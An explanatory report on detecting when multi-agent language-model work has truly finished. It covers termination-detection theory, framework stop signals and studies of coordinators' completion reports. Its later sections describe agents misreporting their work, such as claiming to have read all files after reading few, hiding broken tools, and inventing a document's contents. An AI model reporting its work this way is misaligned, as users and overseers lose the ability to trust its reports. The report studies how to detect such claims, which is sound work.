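# Detecting when multi-agent work has finished without relying on the coordinating agent's report

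## What it means for the work of many agents to be finished

Termination detection is the problem of establishing that a computation shared by many separate processes has ended. Dijkstra and Scholten, in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*, and Nissim Francez, working independently, introduced it in 1980 for networks of computers, and it was studied a good deal over the following decade. Engineers now face the same problem in software that divides a task among several language-model agents, where one agent usually tells the user that the task is done. That report can be false even when every agent has reported its own part accurately, so confirming that the work has ended requires other evidence.

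### Agents, coordinators and the runtime

A language model takes text as input and produces text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are ordinary programs such as a web search, a file reader or a command line, and returning each tool's output to the model so it can choose the next step. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

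A multi-agent system runs several agents, each with its own conversation history. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends that beginners use a lead agent that splits the task, starts other agents on the parts and combines what they return. The lead agent is the coordinator (some products say manager or orchestrator), and the agents under it are workers. Much of the point of delegating is to keep what a worker reads out of the coordinator's context, the limited amount of text that a model can take in at once. A worker therefore typically returns a short summary, and the coordinator sees only what its workers send.

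The agents run on top of a runtime, which is conventional software. A model can start a worker or deliver a message only by writing a request that the runtime carries out. The runtime can therefore record which agents it started and which messages it delivered, and that record does not depend on what agents write about their own progress.

Workers can often delegate to workers of their own. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, allows three layers of workers below the main conversation by default. The default in another agent runtime is five, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, and Docker caps delegation chains at ten levels. Dijkstra and Scholten's "diffusing computation" has the same structure. It starts at one machine and spreads as machines repeatedly hand subtasks to their neighbors.

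### A review of forty files

Coordinator C asks worker A to review 40 files for bugs. A hands 10 of the files to another worker, B, without telling C. A reviews the other 30 and reports back while B is still reading. C's list of workers contains only A, which is idle, so C tells the user that the review is complete.

This failure can happen even when the models work properly. A's report may be accurate about the 30 files that A read. C's mistake is to treat its own list of workers as complete. If A's report doesn't mention B, C can't learn about B from it, however carefully C reads it.

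Whether this can happen in a product depends on small design choices. In an interactive Claude Code session, a worker that has started background workers waits for their results before it finishes, which would keep A open until B was done. When a developer runs the same software from a script or through its software development kit, the worker waits only for workers it started in the foreground, and a background worker that outlasts it reports to the main conversation instead. In OpenClaw, a parent agent sees reports only from its direct children and is supposed to combine their results before reporting up to the next level. If a child's completion message arrives after the main agent has sent its final answer, the main agent should, according to the documentation, respond with a marker that suppresses any visible reply.

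### Active, passive and in transit

The theory describes such situations with very few terms. A process is active while it is working on the task and passive while it waits. The messages that carry the work (C's request, A's report) are basic messages; a system may also send control messages, which serve only to detect termination and leave the state of the receiver unchanged. Matocha and Camp (1998), in *A taxonomy of distributed termination detection algorithms*, give four rules for how processes behave:

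1. A process can begin the computation in either state.
2. The change from active to passive can happen at any moment.
3. Passive processes send no basic messages; all of those come from active ones.
4. The arrival of a basic message is the one event that turns a passive process active.

Global termination is the state in which every process is passive and no basic message is in transit. Chandy, in *Termination Detection*, expresses the second half by counting. If $s_k$ is the number of messages that processes have sent on channel $k$ and $r_k$ the number that they have received from it, the computation has terminated exactly when

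$$\text{every process is passive} \quad\text{and}\quad s_k = r_k \ \text{ for every channel } k.$$

Both halves matter, as the file review shows when one follows it moment by moment.

| Moment | C | A | B | In transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C has just sent its request | passive | passive | passive | the request to A |
| A reads the first files | passive | active | passive | nothing |
| A hands over ten files | passive | active | passive | the request to B |
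| A reports to C | passive | passive | active | A's report |
| C declares the review complete | active | passive | active | nothing |
| B has reported, and C has dealt with the findings | passive | passive | passive | nothing |

Only the last row is a terminated state. In the first row all three agents are idle, so a test that checked only the agents would report that the review had finished when it had not yet started. A passive agent also may not be finished. For example, C is passive for most of the run simply because it is waiting for A.

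Rules 3 and 4 imply that once all processes are passive and no messages are in transit, the system stays in that state permanently. Only an active process can send a message, and a passive process can become active only by receiving one. Computer scientists call termination a stable property because it remains true once it becomes true. Every detection algorithm relies on this stability, which means that evidence of termination does not go out of date.

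Agent software fits these rules only if its designers count the right things as processes and messages. For example, a background worker in Claude Code can leave a shell command running after its turn ends, and the runtime notifies the worker when the command exits. If the designers count only agents as processes, the worker appears passive and then wakes with no active process to account for it, which breaks the rules. Counting the running command as an active process fixes this. Similarly, a timer set to wake an agent tomorrow must count as a message in transit.

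### Why no process can see the whole system

In the standard model, processes share no memory or clock, and messages take a finite but unpredictable time to arrive. A process learns about another only from messages, which describe the sender as it was when it sent them, so no process can observe all the others at a single instant. *Termination Detection* (Pai, 2018) points out that a process an observer has not yet reached can therefore send work to one the observer has already found passive. For example, C might query B, find it idle, and then query A just after A has handed B the ten files and finished its own work. C would wrongly conclude from two true answers that all the work was finished. Because simple polling can fail in this way, detection algorithms look for a consistent snapshot, a set of recorded states that could all have held at the same time.

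A process may be able to tell that its own part is over without knowing that the whole computation is over. *Termination Detection of Local Computations* (Godard, Métivier and Tel, 2010) distinguishes computations with no termination detection, those in which processes detect their local termination, those whose end a distributed observer can detect, and those in which global termination is detectable. These form a strict hierarchy, so a network can compute an answer without being able to recognize that it has finished. In the example, A reports local termination, and C reads the report as a statement of global termination.

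The restriction is milder when a single runtime on one machine starts every agent and carries every message, because the runtime's tables then act as the shared memory that the standard model rules out. *VERDICT* (2026), a system in which agents verify a program's functions, works this way. Its orchestrator, which is scheduling software, ends the run when its queue contains only idle or permanently stopped agents and no events are pending. This is nearly the definition of global termination. The difficulty returns when agents run on several machines or a tool starts something that the runtime does not list.

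### Four questions that "finished" runs together

Someone who asks whether the file review is finished may want to know any of the following.

- **Has all activity stopped?** It has not while B is reading or a message is waiting for delivery.
- **Is the result correct?** All three agents can be idle and the review can still have missed a bug.
- **Can later effects still occur?** B may have asked an outside service to post its comments an hour from now.
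- **Will the work ever stop?** B may be rereading the same file in an endless loop.

Termination detection determines whether any activity remains. Late effects need separate treatment, since a request already lodged with an outside service can take effect after every agent has gone quiet. Correctness needs outcome verification, a check of the result itself. Deadlocked agents can also count as terminated. If A is waiting for C to clarify the request while C is waiting for A's report, both are passive and nothing is in transit, so the definition of global termination holds. Matocha and Camp accordingly place termination and deadlock under one heading, quiescence, the state in which all processes wait and no messages remain. To tell the two apart, a system has to compare the quiet state with a list of its obligations. *VERDICT* does this by requiring that an agent "converges" only if it is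 idle, no pending event targets it, and it has discharged every obligation that it tracks.

Detecting that work has stopped is far easier than predicting whether it ever will. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. This halting problem does not make termination detection hopeless, as is sometimes thought, because a detector only has to recognize that the work has stopped after it has done so. If B loops forever, a correct detector never reports that the work has stopped.

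Engineers usually deal with the prediction by forcing the run to end. *VERDICT* gives each agent a budget of work cycles and each round of work a time limit, so every agent must eventually fall idle or stop for good. If all agents stop for good, the orchestrator discards any pending events. In *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026), a coordinator tracks its active assignments and decides at each point whether to dispatch more workers, wait or finish. If it reaches an execution limit before it decides to finish, it gathers the reports available in the remaining time and returns the supported findings and the outstanding gaps. Such limits guarantee that the run stops, but they may stop it before the work is done. Listing the gaps keeps the user from mistaking an interrupted run for a finished one.

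### Two errors and two requirements

A system can misjudge the end of a run in two ways. Premature termination means declaring the run finished while work remains. In the file review, the user may merge code that includes ten unread files, the runtime may shut B down halfway through, and B's findings will arrive when nobody is waiting for them, if they arrive at all. Missing termination means not declaring the run finished when no work remains. In the file review, this happens if B has reported and all three agents are idle, but the user keeps watching a progress indicator and the next stage of the project does not start.

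In practice, multi-agent systems can stop too early or too late. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) classifies 944 problem reports from 21 projects. One category, premature termination, covers runs that stop before all agents have completed their tasks. For example, a user of the workflow builder Flowise reported a chain that stopped at its first agent and never ran the others. Another category, termination failure, covers runs that continue after a valid stopping condition. For example, a user of the AutoGen framework found that termination on the receiving agent did not end the program. This category is a little wider than missing termination because it also includes agents that continue doing needless work. Because the collection consists of complaints, it doesn't show what share of runs fail.

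*DIG to Heal* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines the same two errors on a graph that links each piece of work to what the agents produced from it. Termination is early if an agent submits a final answer while some outstanding piece of work, such as B's ten files, has no path leading to that answer. Termination is missing if no outstanding work remains and no final answer appears within a set time. Early termination can look like efficiency when only running time is tracked. In the paper's experiments, teams without a repair mechanism sometimes ran faster and seemed to have fewer faults, in part because they left failures unresolved and could submit incomplete solutions.

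A detector has to avoid both errors, and this gives two requirements, which Fokkink, Karlos and Tatman (2026), in *A Fault-Tolerant Version of Safra's Termination Detection Algorithm*, state under their usual names:

- *Safety*: when the detector announces termination, the system had in fact terminated at some point in the past.
- *Liveness*: if the system has terminated, the detector eventually announces it.

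Safety and liveness are each trivial to achieve alone. A detector that never announces completion is safe, and one that announces it immediately on every run is live. C announces completion whenever the workers it knows about are idle, so it behaves like the detector that announces immediately whenever A delegates work without reporting it.

The safety requirement allows the announcement to come after the work has ended. Termination is stable, so a system that had terminated a minute ago is still terminated now, and a late announcement is still true. A false announcement is a worse error than a late one because somebody may already have merged the code in response. The liveness requirement sets no deadline. "Eventually" may mean a millisecond or a week, and an operator who cannot wait a week will add a timeout, but its expiry is not evidence that the work has ended.

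Neither requirement specifies which part of the system should detect that the work has finished. Chandy assigns detection to the operating system, which watches the computation from outside. In a team of agents, the runtime is in the corresponding position. Having the runtime detect completion removes the dependence on C's list of workers, but it does not make the detector easy to get right. When Fokkink and colleagues model-checked their own detection algorithm, using software to explore the possible orders of events, they found a subtle bug in the version they had built on.

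## How agent software decides that a run is over

An agent works in a loop, and its run ends when the runtime reads a particular signal and leaves the loop. Qin Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, a formal model of agent programs, divides one pass through the loop into seven steps:

1. The runtime sends the conversation so far to the model, which writes a reply.
2. The runtime extracts an action from the reply.
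3. It looks up the tool that the action names.
4. It runs the tool.
5. It formats the tool's output as text.
6. It writes a summary to memory.
7. If the action was "terminate", it leaves the loop. Otherwise it appends the output to the conversation and returns to step 1.

The runtime decides to stop in step 7, but it bases that decision only on what the model produced in step 1. Many products use an even simpler test. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes a loop that ends when the model returns a final output, defined as text of the expected type with no tool calls. If the model requests a tool, the runtime runs it and calls the model again. If the model hands over to another agent, the loop continues with that agent.

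Anthropic's *Agent loop* gives an example in which Claude repairs a login bug. Claude calls tools for three turns, editing a file and rerunning the tests in the last one, and then writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." The run ends because this reply contains no tool call. The runtime does not evaluate what the reply says. A reply of "I will now check the remaining files" would also end the run if the model mistakenly left out the tool call.

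### Where the stop signal comes from

Agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build agents, use five main kinds of stop signal.

| What the runtime reads | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A reply without tool calls | model | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
| A call to a special "finish" tool | model | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT |
| A fixed phrase in the reply | model | CAMEL, AutoGen |
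| An event or condition in the program's state | runtime | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify |
| A limit on turns, time or spending | runtime | Semantic Kernel, and many others as a backstop |

Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, surveyed 17 frameworks to find out how each one normally decides that a run is over. Thirteen rely on a signal from the model and three on a rule in the runtime. They left CrewAI unclassified because its documentation gives an iteration limit but no criterion for normal completion. They picked the frameworks to cover the field, so 13 of 17 isn't an estimate of how much deployed software relies on the model's signal.

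A stopping rule that the runtime applies can still depend on the model's output. For example, a LlamaIndex workflow stops when one of its steps returns a stop event, and a developer can write a step that returns this event whenever a model's reply contains the word "done".

Wang and colleagues also read the source code of five runtimes used in voice assistants, home automation and coding. All five check for tool calls to decide whether a run is over, and some also set a limit. In the coding runtime OpenHands, a text reply without a tool call sets the run's status to "finished", which the code defines as having completed the current task. OpenHands has a separate status for agents that are stuck, but an agent that stops calling tools halfway through its work is still marked "finished". A coordinator that reads this status is therefore relying on the worker's own signal, even though the runtime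 recorded it.

In 663 configuration files from GitHub, Qin Liu found six alternatives to a finish tool: an iteration limit (in 86 files), a matched phrase, a limit on conversation rounds, logic inside the framework, an end node in a workflow graph, and a setting that forbids further delegation. In the formal model, all six return the current state unchanged, as "terminate" does. The returned state therefore doesn't show why the loop stopped, so a runtime that uses the reason has to record it separately.

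In a larger set of 835 files, 483 defined no finish tool. Of these, 300 left stopping to the framework, 95 had only a limit, and 88 had no stopping mechanism that Liu's checker could find. Some of the 88 may still be safe, because developers often put part of an agent's definition in Python code that the checker did not read.

### How accurately models report their progress

Most frameworks stop on the model's signal, so its accuracy matters. Wang and colleagues tested it on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools to help a simulated customer with problems such as a faulty phone connection. The benchmark scores success from the state of the simulated environment, regardless of what the agent says.

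They added one instruction, that every message to the customer must end with a tag naming the task's current stage. The four stages were gathering information, ready to act, changes made but work remaining, and completed. To find the correct tag, they replayed the conversation up to that message in a fresh environment and read its state. The state is the same whether the agent is gathering information or ready to act, so they accepted either tag on messages sent before the first action.

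Eleven models attempted all the telecom tasks. Four usually left the tag out. The other seven gave these percentages of correct tags:

| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6 | 5.8 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4 | 11.5 | 87.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.5 | about 16 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 42.3 | 67.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 96.4 | about 54 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6 | 74.1 | 63.8 |
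| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6 | 100.0 | 48.1 |

The older GPT models and Claude Sonnet 5 did badly once work was under way. Most of their wrong tags were for a stage the task had already passed, which would not make a runtime stop early. But among the five models that did worst mid-task, 10% to 18% of the well-formed wrong tags were "completed" while work remained, and a runtime that trusted those tags would have abandoned the task.

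GPT-6 Astra had the opposite problem. It was right at all 726 mid-task checkpoints but at only 65 of 135 after completion, where every wrong tag named an earlier stage. These errors include all 42 checkpoints where the customer had not yet confirmed the repair with something like "fixed" or "thanks", and all 18 that followed a transfer to a human agent. This looks like caution, though Wang and colleagues note that their keyword test for customer confirmation can't establish the cause. Because of these errors, a runtime that stops on the tag would end the run late or not at all.

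Astra's figures also depend on how the runtime parses the reply. Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, a structured data format, and the study's strict parser found no valid tag in any of them, so a runtime using that parser would have scored Astra at 0% throughout. The table's percentages for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were calculated after removing the wrapper.

A model's reports can also fail to match the outcome of its work. In one run, GPT-5.5 solved the customer's problem even though both of its mid-task tags were wrong. In another, the model called the benchmark's "done" tool, which ended the run, even though the measured connection speed was 27.5 Mbps, below the required 200.

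### Reports at fixed points in a task

In a natural conversation, the stage, the length of the dialogue and the available actions all change together. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* therefore adds a more controlled test, StageIF. It has 12 invented scenarios about scheduling and customer support, each with a scripted history and five checkpoints. At four checkpoints the model should report the stage, and at the fifth it should call a tool without reporting. A program determines the correct answer from the recorded state before anyone reads the model's reply.

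The main score for a stage $z$ is

$$\theta_z = \Pr(M = E = F = V = 1 \mid D = 1,\ Z = z),$$

where $D=1$ means that a report is due and $Z$ is the true stage. The model succeeds only if it writes a message instead of calling a tool ($M$), includes a report ($E$), formats it correctly ($F$) and names the right stage ($V$).

Six of the seven models in the main test scored significantly higher at the finished checkpoint than at the earlier ones, by 29 to 89 points. Qwen3.5-35B, for example, scored 97.9% when the task was finished and 2.9% when one step was done and another remained. GPT-5.5 was the exception, with mediocre scores at every stage. Most failures were missing reports or tool calls made in place of reports. On τ²-bench, however, the models with the weakest mid-task scores usually reported the wrong stage.

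Telling the model the true stage hardly helped. For the six models with a clear gap, the data are consistent with a reduction of at most a sixth. A reminder at the end of the conversation raised scores by at most 9.3 points, and letting the models reason first didn't remove the gap either. So the models can't be failing mainly because they don't know the stage, but the tests don't identify the main reason.

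The same model's results also vary between settings. Claude Opus 5 was right at 98.8% of finished checkpoints in StageIF but at only 63.6% on τ²-bench. An engineer can't assume that a model's reliability in one application will hold in another.

### When another system has the remaining step

One StageIF experiment closely resembles an agent delegating work. Wang and colleagues tested two versions, and in both the model had completed only the first of two steps, so the correct report was that work remained. In the changed version, they removed the tool for the second step and added a field stating that another system would handle it.

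False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% of responses across nine models. The rate rose in every model, by between 9 and 88 percentage points. Part of the increase came from models that had previously left out the report and now gave a wrong one.

The experiment withdrew the tool and reassigned the step at the same time, so the 58-point rise can be attributed only to the two changes together. A follow-up with eight models tested the changes separately and found that each increased false completion. Neither experiment shows that the models misunderstood the state of the task. A model may take "completed" to mean that it has nothing left to do, and in that sense its report is correct.

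Worker A in the file review is in nearly the same position once B has the last ten files, so "completed" from A may mean only that A's own part is finished. The experiment used scripted tasks with a single model, so the 64.4% isn't an estimate for real teams, but it shows how much handing over a step can change the report.

### How much the stopping rule affects the work

A bad stop signal can reduce task completion as well as the accuracy of reports. Wang and colleagues had eight models carry out the 12 scenarios in a simulated environment that checked every action. In one configuration, each model had to end its messages with a stage marker, and the runtime ended the session if the marker was missing or was "completed". In the other, the runtime checked only whether the reply contained a tool call. The models finished 40.8% of tasks in the first configuration and 53.8% in the second, a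 difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 19.4).

In the marker configuration, 22.7% of sessions ended early because a marker was missing, and only 1.6% because a "completed" marker came too soon. Under the simpler rule, 45.5% of sessions stalled because the model wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add.

The average difference of 13 points doesn't measure the effect of the stopping rule alone, because only the marker configuration included the reporting instructions, which may have changed how the models worked. The difference also varied widely between models. Qwen3.5-35B finished 2 of 72 tasks with markers and 51 without them, while the larger Qwen3.5-122B did 25 points better with markers.

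A separate replay of 336 recorded sessions better isolates the effect of the stopping rule. The researchers worked out where each rule would have ended each session. Stopping on the environment's state gave 164 correct endings, compared with 114 for stopping on the model's marker. In live runs under the runtime-owned rule, the model finished 81.1% of tasks with one wording of the message telling it to continue and 40.8% with another, so what the runtime does after refusing to stop also matters a great deal.

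A runtime can also require evidence before it accepts the model's signal that the run is over. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Jason Liu (2026) tests a scheme in which the agent must link every claim in its answer to a recorded tool result. An ordinary program then checks that the results exist, concern the right subject and dates, and yield the claimed values. If any check fails, the agent continues.

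Liu planted eight kinds of fault in each of 36 synthetic tasks, giving 288 cases in which the agent should not have stopped. A runtime that accepted the model's completion signal stopped wrongly in 252 of them, and the number was the same when the model was asked to check itself. A second model that read the whole record wrongly accepted 56 of the 288 cases and rejected 18 of 36 sound answers. The evidence check accepted no faulty cases and rejected no sound answers.

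These figures show that a bare signal carries almost no information about the planted faults, but not how common such faults are in practice. When Jason Liu let agents continue after a rejection, the evidence check allowed no premature endings in 66 unfinished runs, while a controller modeled on existing software allowed 40. The check added about 0.9 turns per run. It establishes only that the recorded results support the answer, so a worker missing from the record could still be running.

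### What a turn limit establishes

Turn limits are the most common backstop, and they do provide a guarantee. Qin Liu models a loop with a limit of $n$ passes as $\text{fix}_n$, which follows two rules:

$$\text{fix}_0\,e\,v \to v, \qquad \text{fix}_n\,e\,v \to e\,(\lambda x.\,\text{fix}_{n-1}\,e\,x)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the current state and $e$ is one pass of the loop. Each pass that continues the loop reduces the limit by one, and at zero the loop returns the current state. By induction, the loop ends after at most $n$ passes, even if the model never calls "terminate". Liu checked the proof by computer.

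The proof assumes that every call to a model or tool returns. If a tool hangs, the agent stays in the same pass indefinitely and never reaches its limit. A coordinator that waits for a worker through a tool call can hang in this way, so it also needs a time limit on the call.

The limit must also cover the loop that could otherwise run without end. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned the source code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could call models or tools without bound. They confirmed 68 such loops in 47 projects. Seventeen were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls, and 14 were conversations between agents with no limit on turns. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty reply from the model by adding the message "Respond with a real output" and calling the model again, with no cap on attempts.

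Hou and colleagues don't count an exit as a bound if it depends on the model's output, since the model may never produce that output. They also found that developers sometimes put a limit in the wrong place, for example by capping an inner agent but not the outer loop that keeps restarting it. The study examined code without running it, so it doesn't show how often these loops fail to stop in use. Its scanner also missed at least seven other such loops.

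Even well-placed limits can be very loose once agents delegate. Suppose every agent may take $n$ turns and start one worker per turn, with $d$ layers of workers below the coordinator. The total number of turns is then at most

$$n\,(1 + n + n^2 + \dots + n^d).$$

With 20 turns and three layers, the limit is 168,420. The run must end if every call returns, but the limit isn't useful for estimating when.

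A limit can also stop a run before the work is finished. In Anthropic's login example, a limit of two turns would have stopped Claude before it edited the file. The runtime would have returned an error marked as a turn-limit stop, with no final response. OpenAI's software raises an exception in the same situation, so both systems distinguish a forced stop from a normal one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several limits, including one that triggers when recent passes have changed nothing, but counts a run as successful only when a verifier confirms that the goal has been met. A limit can also be too high. *AgentLoop* (2026) notes that agents with fixed budgets may continue after further work has stopped adding anything.

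A turn limit caps the number of turns one agent's loop can take. When the coordinator, C, reaches its limit in the file review, it will take no further turns in that run, but B may still be reading its ten files and A's report may still be waiting for delivery.

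## False completion claims by coordinating agents and their causes

In the file review, coordinator C tells the user that the work is complete while worker B is still reading ten files. C makes this mistake because nothing it can see mentions B. The same false statement could also have other causes. Altogether there are three:

- The coordinator cannot see the outstanding work, as in the file review.
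- The coordinator repeats a worker's claim without checking it. For example, A reports that it has read all 40 files although it opened only 25, and C passes this on to the user.
- The coordinator misstates what its own records show. For example, A's report says that B still has ten files, and C tells the user that the review is complete anyway.

Each cause needs a different remedy. A complete list of running agents would prevent the error when C doesn't know about B. The list wouldn't help if A had stopped early and misreported its work, and someone would have to compare A's report with the files A opened. If A's report already mentions the ten files, C has all the information it needs, and a check only has to compare C's answer with the messages C received.

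An agent can make any of these errors without intending to deceive. Researchers usually compare an agent's report with a record of what it did and count the mismatches, whatever their cause. The agent's intent also doesn't change the harm to the user, since merging unread code is equally risky whether the agent lied or made a mistake.

### Comparing reports with the record

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested agents on jobs much like the file review. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios, and each asks for a one-page brief based on many files:

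| Scenario | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Security review of an infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Vetting of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 |

Every job was feasible. The researchers broke no tools, and each set of files fitted into the context window of every proprietary model. They applied no pressure in the prompts and asked the agent to state how it had scoped its review. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line products, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four models with downloadable weights ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios. This gave 1,140 runs.

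To find out which files an agent had looked at, Smyth and colleagues listed every line of text that occurred in only one file. They counted a file as touched if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool the agent used. One such line in a search result was enough, but the file's name alone was not. Because this rule is lenient, the study understates how much material agents left unread.

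Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the agent's final answer, its saved report and the list of untouched files. It sorted the incomplete runs into three groups, by whether the agent admitted the gap, left it undisclosed, or falsely claimed a full review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading.

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs (774 of 1,140), and 80.4% of those incomplete runs were misleading. The table gives the results for each model. The last three columns are percentages of the incomplete runs.

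| Model | Incomplete runs (%) | Gap undisclosed | False claim of full review | Misleading in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 0.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 8.3 | 58.3 | 66.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 1.9 | 73.6 | 75.5 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 65.9 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 8.8 | 73.7 | 82.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 18.7 | 64.0 | 82.7 |
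| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 85.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 22.4 | 62.7 | 85.1 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 56.1 | 34.1 | 90.2 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 37.3 | 57.6 | 94.9 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 39.7 | 56.4 | 96.2 |

Some false claims were extreme. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 touched 175 of 221 program files and told the user that it had read all of them, "not a sample". Undisclosed gaps are harder to notice because every sentence in the report can be true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but compiling a file does not show its text to the model, and 85 of the files never entered its context.

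Some agents reported their work honestly. In another proof review, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and called the 113 unread proofs in one folder "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

Smyth and colleagues checked the judge by having it assess each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times. All eight verdicts matched for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were about whether a report had falsely claimed a full review or merely left the gap undisclosed, and both verdicts count as misleading. The headline figure therefore depends little on chance variation in the judge, although repeated judging can't reveal an error that the judge makes consistently.

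In runs without delegation, the agent's conversation contains every tool output, so these false claims clearly misstate its records. A short program that compares the list of files with the tool outputs would find the discrepancy without using a model.

### Defects missed behind a complete-looking report

Smyth and colleagues found that runs falsely claiming a full review missed 58.2% of the defects planted in their scenarios, compared with 42.0% for runs that left a gap undisclosed and 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

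Agents reported 83.2% of defects when all the necessary lines had entered their context and only 1.8% otherwise, so the false claim itself doesn't cause the misses. Runs that admitted their gaps had the highest miss rate, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was partial and could ask for the rest. A false claim of full coverage gives users no such warning.

Touching every file did not guarantee a thorough review. Only 19.3% of all runs read every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines. Reading the right line was sometimes not enough either. When the researchers gave a model a single defective proof to approve, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and then certified that they had checked the argument line by line. A record of file reads can't be used to detect that kind of false claim, because the agent did read the file.

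In 8 of 200 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen, the agent delivered no review, so an operator who took the end of the run as a sign of completion would have received nothing. Some of these runs ended with a message that work was continuing, and others stopped early without the delegated review. The researchers reran all eight, and each produced a complete review.

These rates should not be generalized to agent work as a whole. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and deliberately made them demanding, with large collections and evidence spread over several files, because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behavior. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

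### What changes when the agent must delegate

In a further experiment, Smyth and colleagues instructed each agent either to do everything alone or to have subagents, which this report calls workers, carry out substantial parts of the work and then combine their findings itself. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI each attempted the same five scenarios 20 times under each instruction, giving 1,200 runs in total.

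| Measure | Delegation forbidden | Delegation required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Lines read, average | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Incomplete reviews reported misleadingly | 276 (80.7%) | 183 (93.8%) |
| Incomplete reviews that admitted the gap | 66 (19.3%) | 12 (6.2%) |

Delegation improved the reviews and left far fewer of them incomplete, which lowered the share of runs with misleading reports from 46% to about 31%. But when a review was incomplete, the coordinator was less likely to disclose the gap. Among incomplete reviews, the share with explicit false claims fell from 60.5% to 50.3%, while undisclosed gaps became much more common.

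Among incomplete reviews, the misleading share rose significantly with delegation for the Claude models. For Claude Fable 5, it rose from 64.9% to 100%, although only 22 of its delegated reviews were incomplete. The share did not change significantly for the GPT models, which were already above 90% without delegation.

The higher rate doesn't prove that delegation makes a model less honest. The reviews left incomplete under delegation are a different set from those left incomplete without it, and many probably had smaller gaps that were easier to overlook. The coordinator may also have been unaware of the gap. The researchers measured coverage by combining the tool outputs of the coordinator and all its workers, but a coordinator normally sees only what its workers send back. If a worker skipped three files and didn't mention it, the omission would show in the combined record but might not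 appear in the coordinator's conversation.

The delegated runs can therefore contain all three causes of false claims. Telling them apart would require comparing each coordinator's report with the messages it received and with a full record of what its workers did. If the messages show unfinished work, the coordinator misstated its own records. If only the workers' tool calls show it, the coordinator either lacked the information or accepted a false report.

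Coordinators can check what workers tell them. In one release review, Claude Fable 5 split 221 files among six subagents and reported that it had verified every serious finding against the source code. All the files had been touched, and the report identified all four planted defects. Such a check confirms the findings workers returned, but it wouldn't by itself reveal a file that no worker opened.

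### Workers' claims passed upward

A coordinator that relies on its workers' summaries is in the same position as a user who relies on an agent's final answer. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, studied how agents report to the person above them when a task can't be done as requested. They write the agent's final report as $R_f$, the full record of its actions as $\tau$ and the goal as $g$. A function $\Phi$ returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. "Upward deception" occurs when

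$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g),$$

which means that the task looks successful from the report but not from the record. Despite the name, the definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended.

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with a built-in obstacle that an honest agent would report. In some tasks the file-reading tools were broken, and in others the file lacked the information needed. A third type had an unreadable file next to a readable decoy with a similar name. The remaining tasks asked the agent to download and use a document, but the agent had no download tool, and in some cases the document did not exist.

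When the reading tools were broken, the share of answers that failed to mention the problem ranged from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-K2. With the decoy, GLM-4.5 used the wrong file without saying so in 90% of cases, while Llama-3.1-405B rarely did. In a significant share of the download tasks, agents invented the document's contents and saved them as a local file. This is especially troublesome for a coordinator, because checking that the expected file exists would not reveal that its contents were invented.

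Adding instructions against this behavior reduced it only a little. Strict answer formats and tasks with several steps made it more common. This matters for delegation because coordinators often ask workers for results in a fixed format. If the format has no field for "could not open the file", the worker has no obvious place to report a failure.

These tasks were impossible by design, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates don't measure how often current workers misreport ordinary assignments. The experiments show that a worker's report can be a poor basis for a coordinator's claim, but they had no coordinating agent, so they don't measure how often coordinators repeat such reports.

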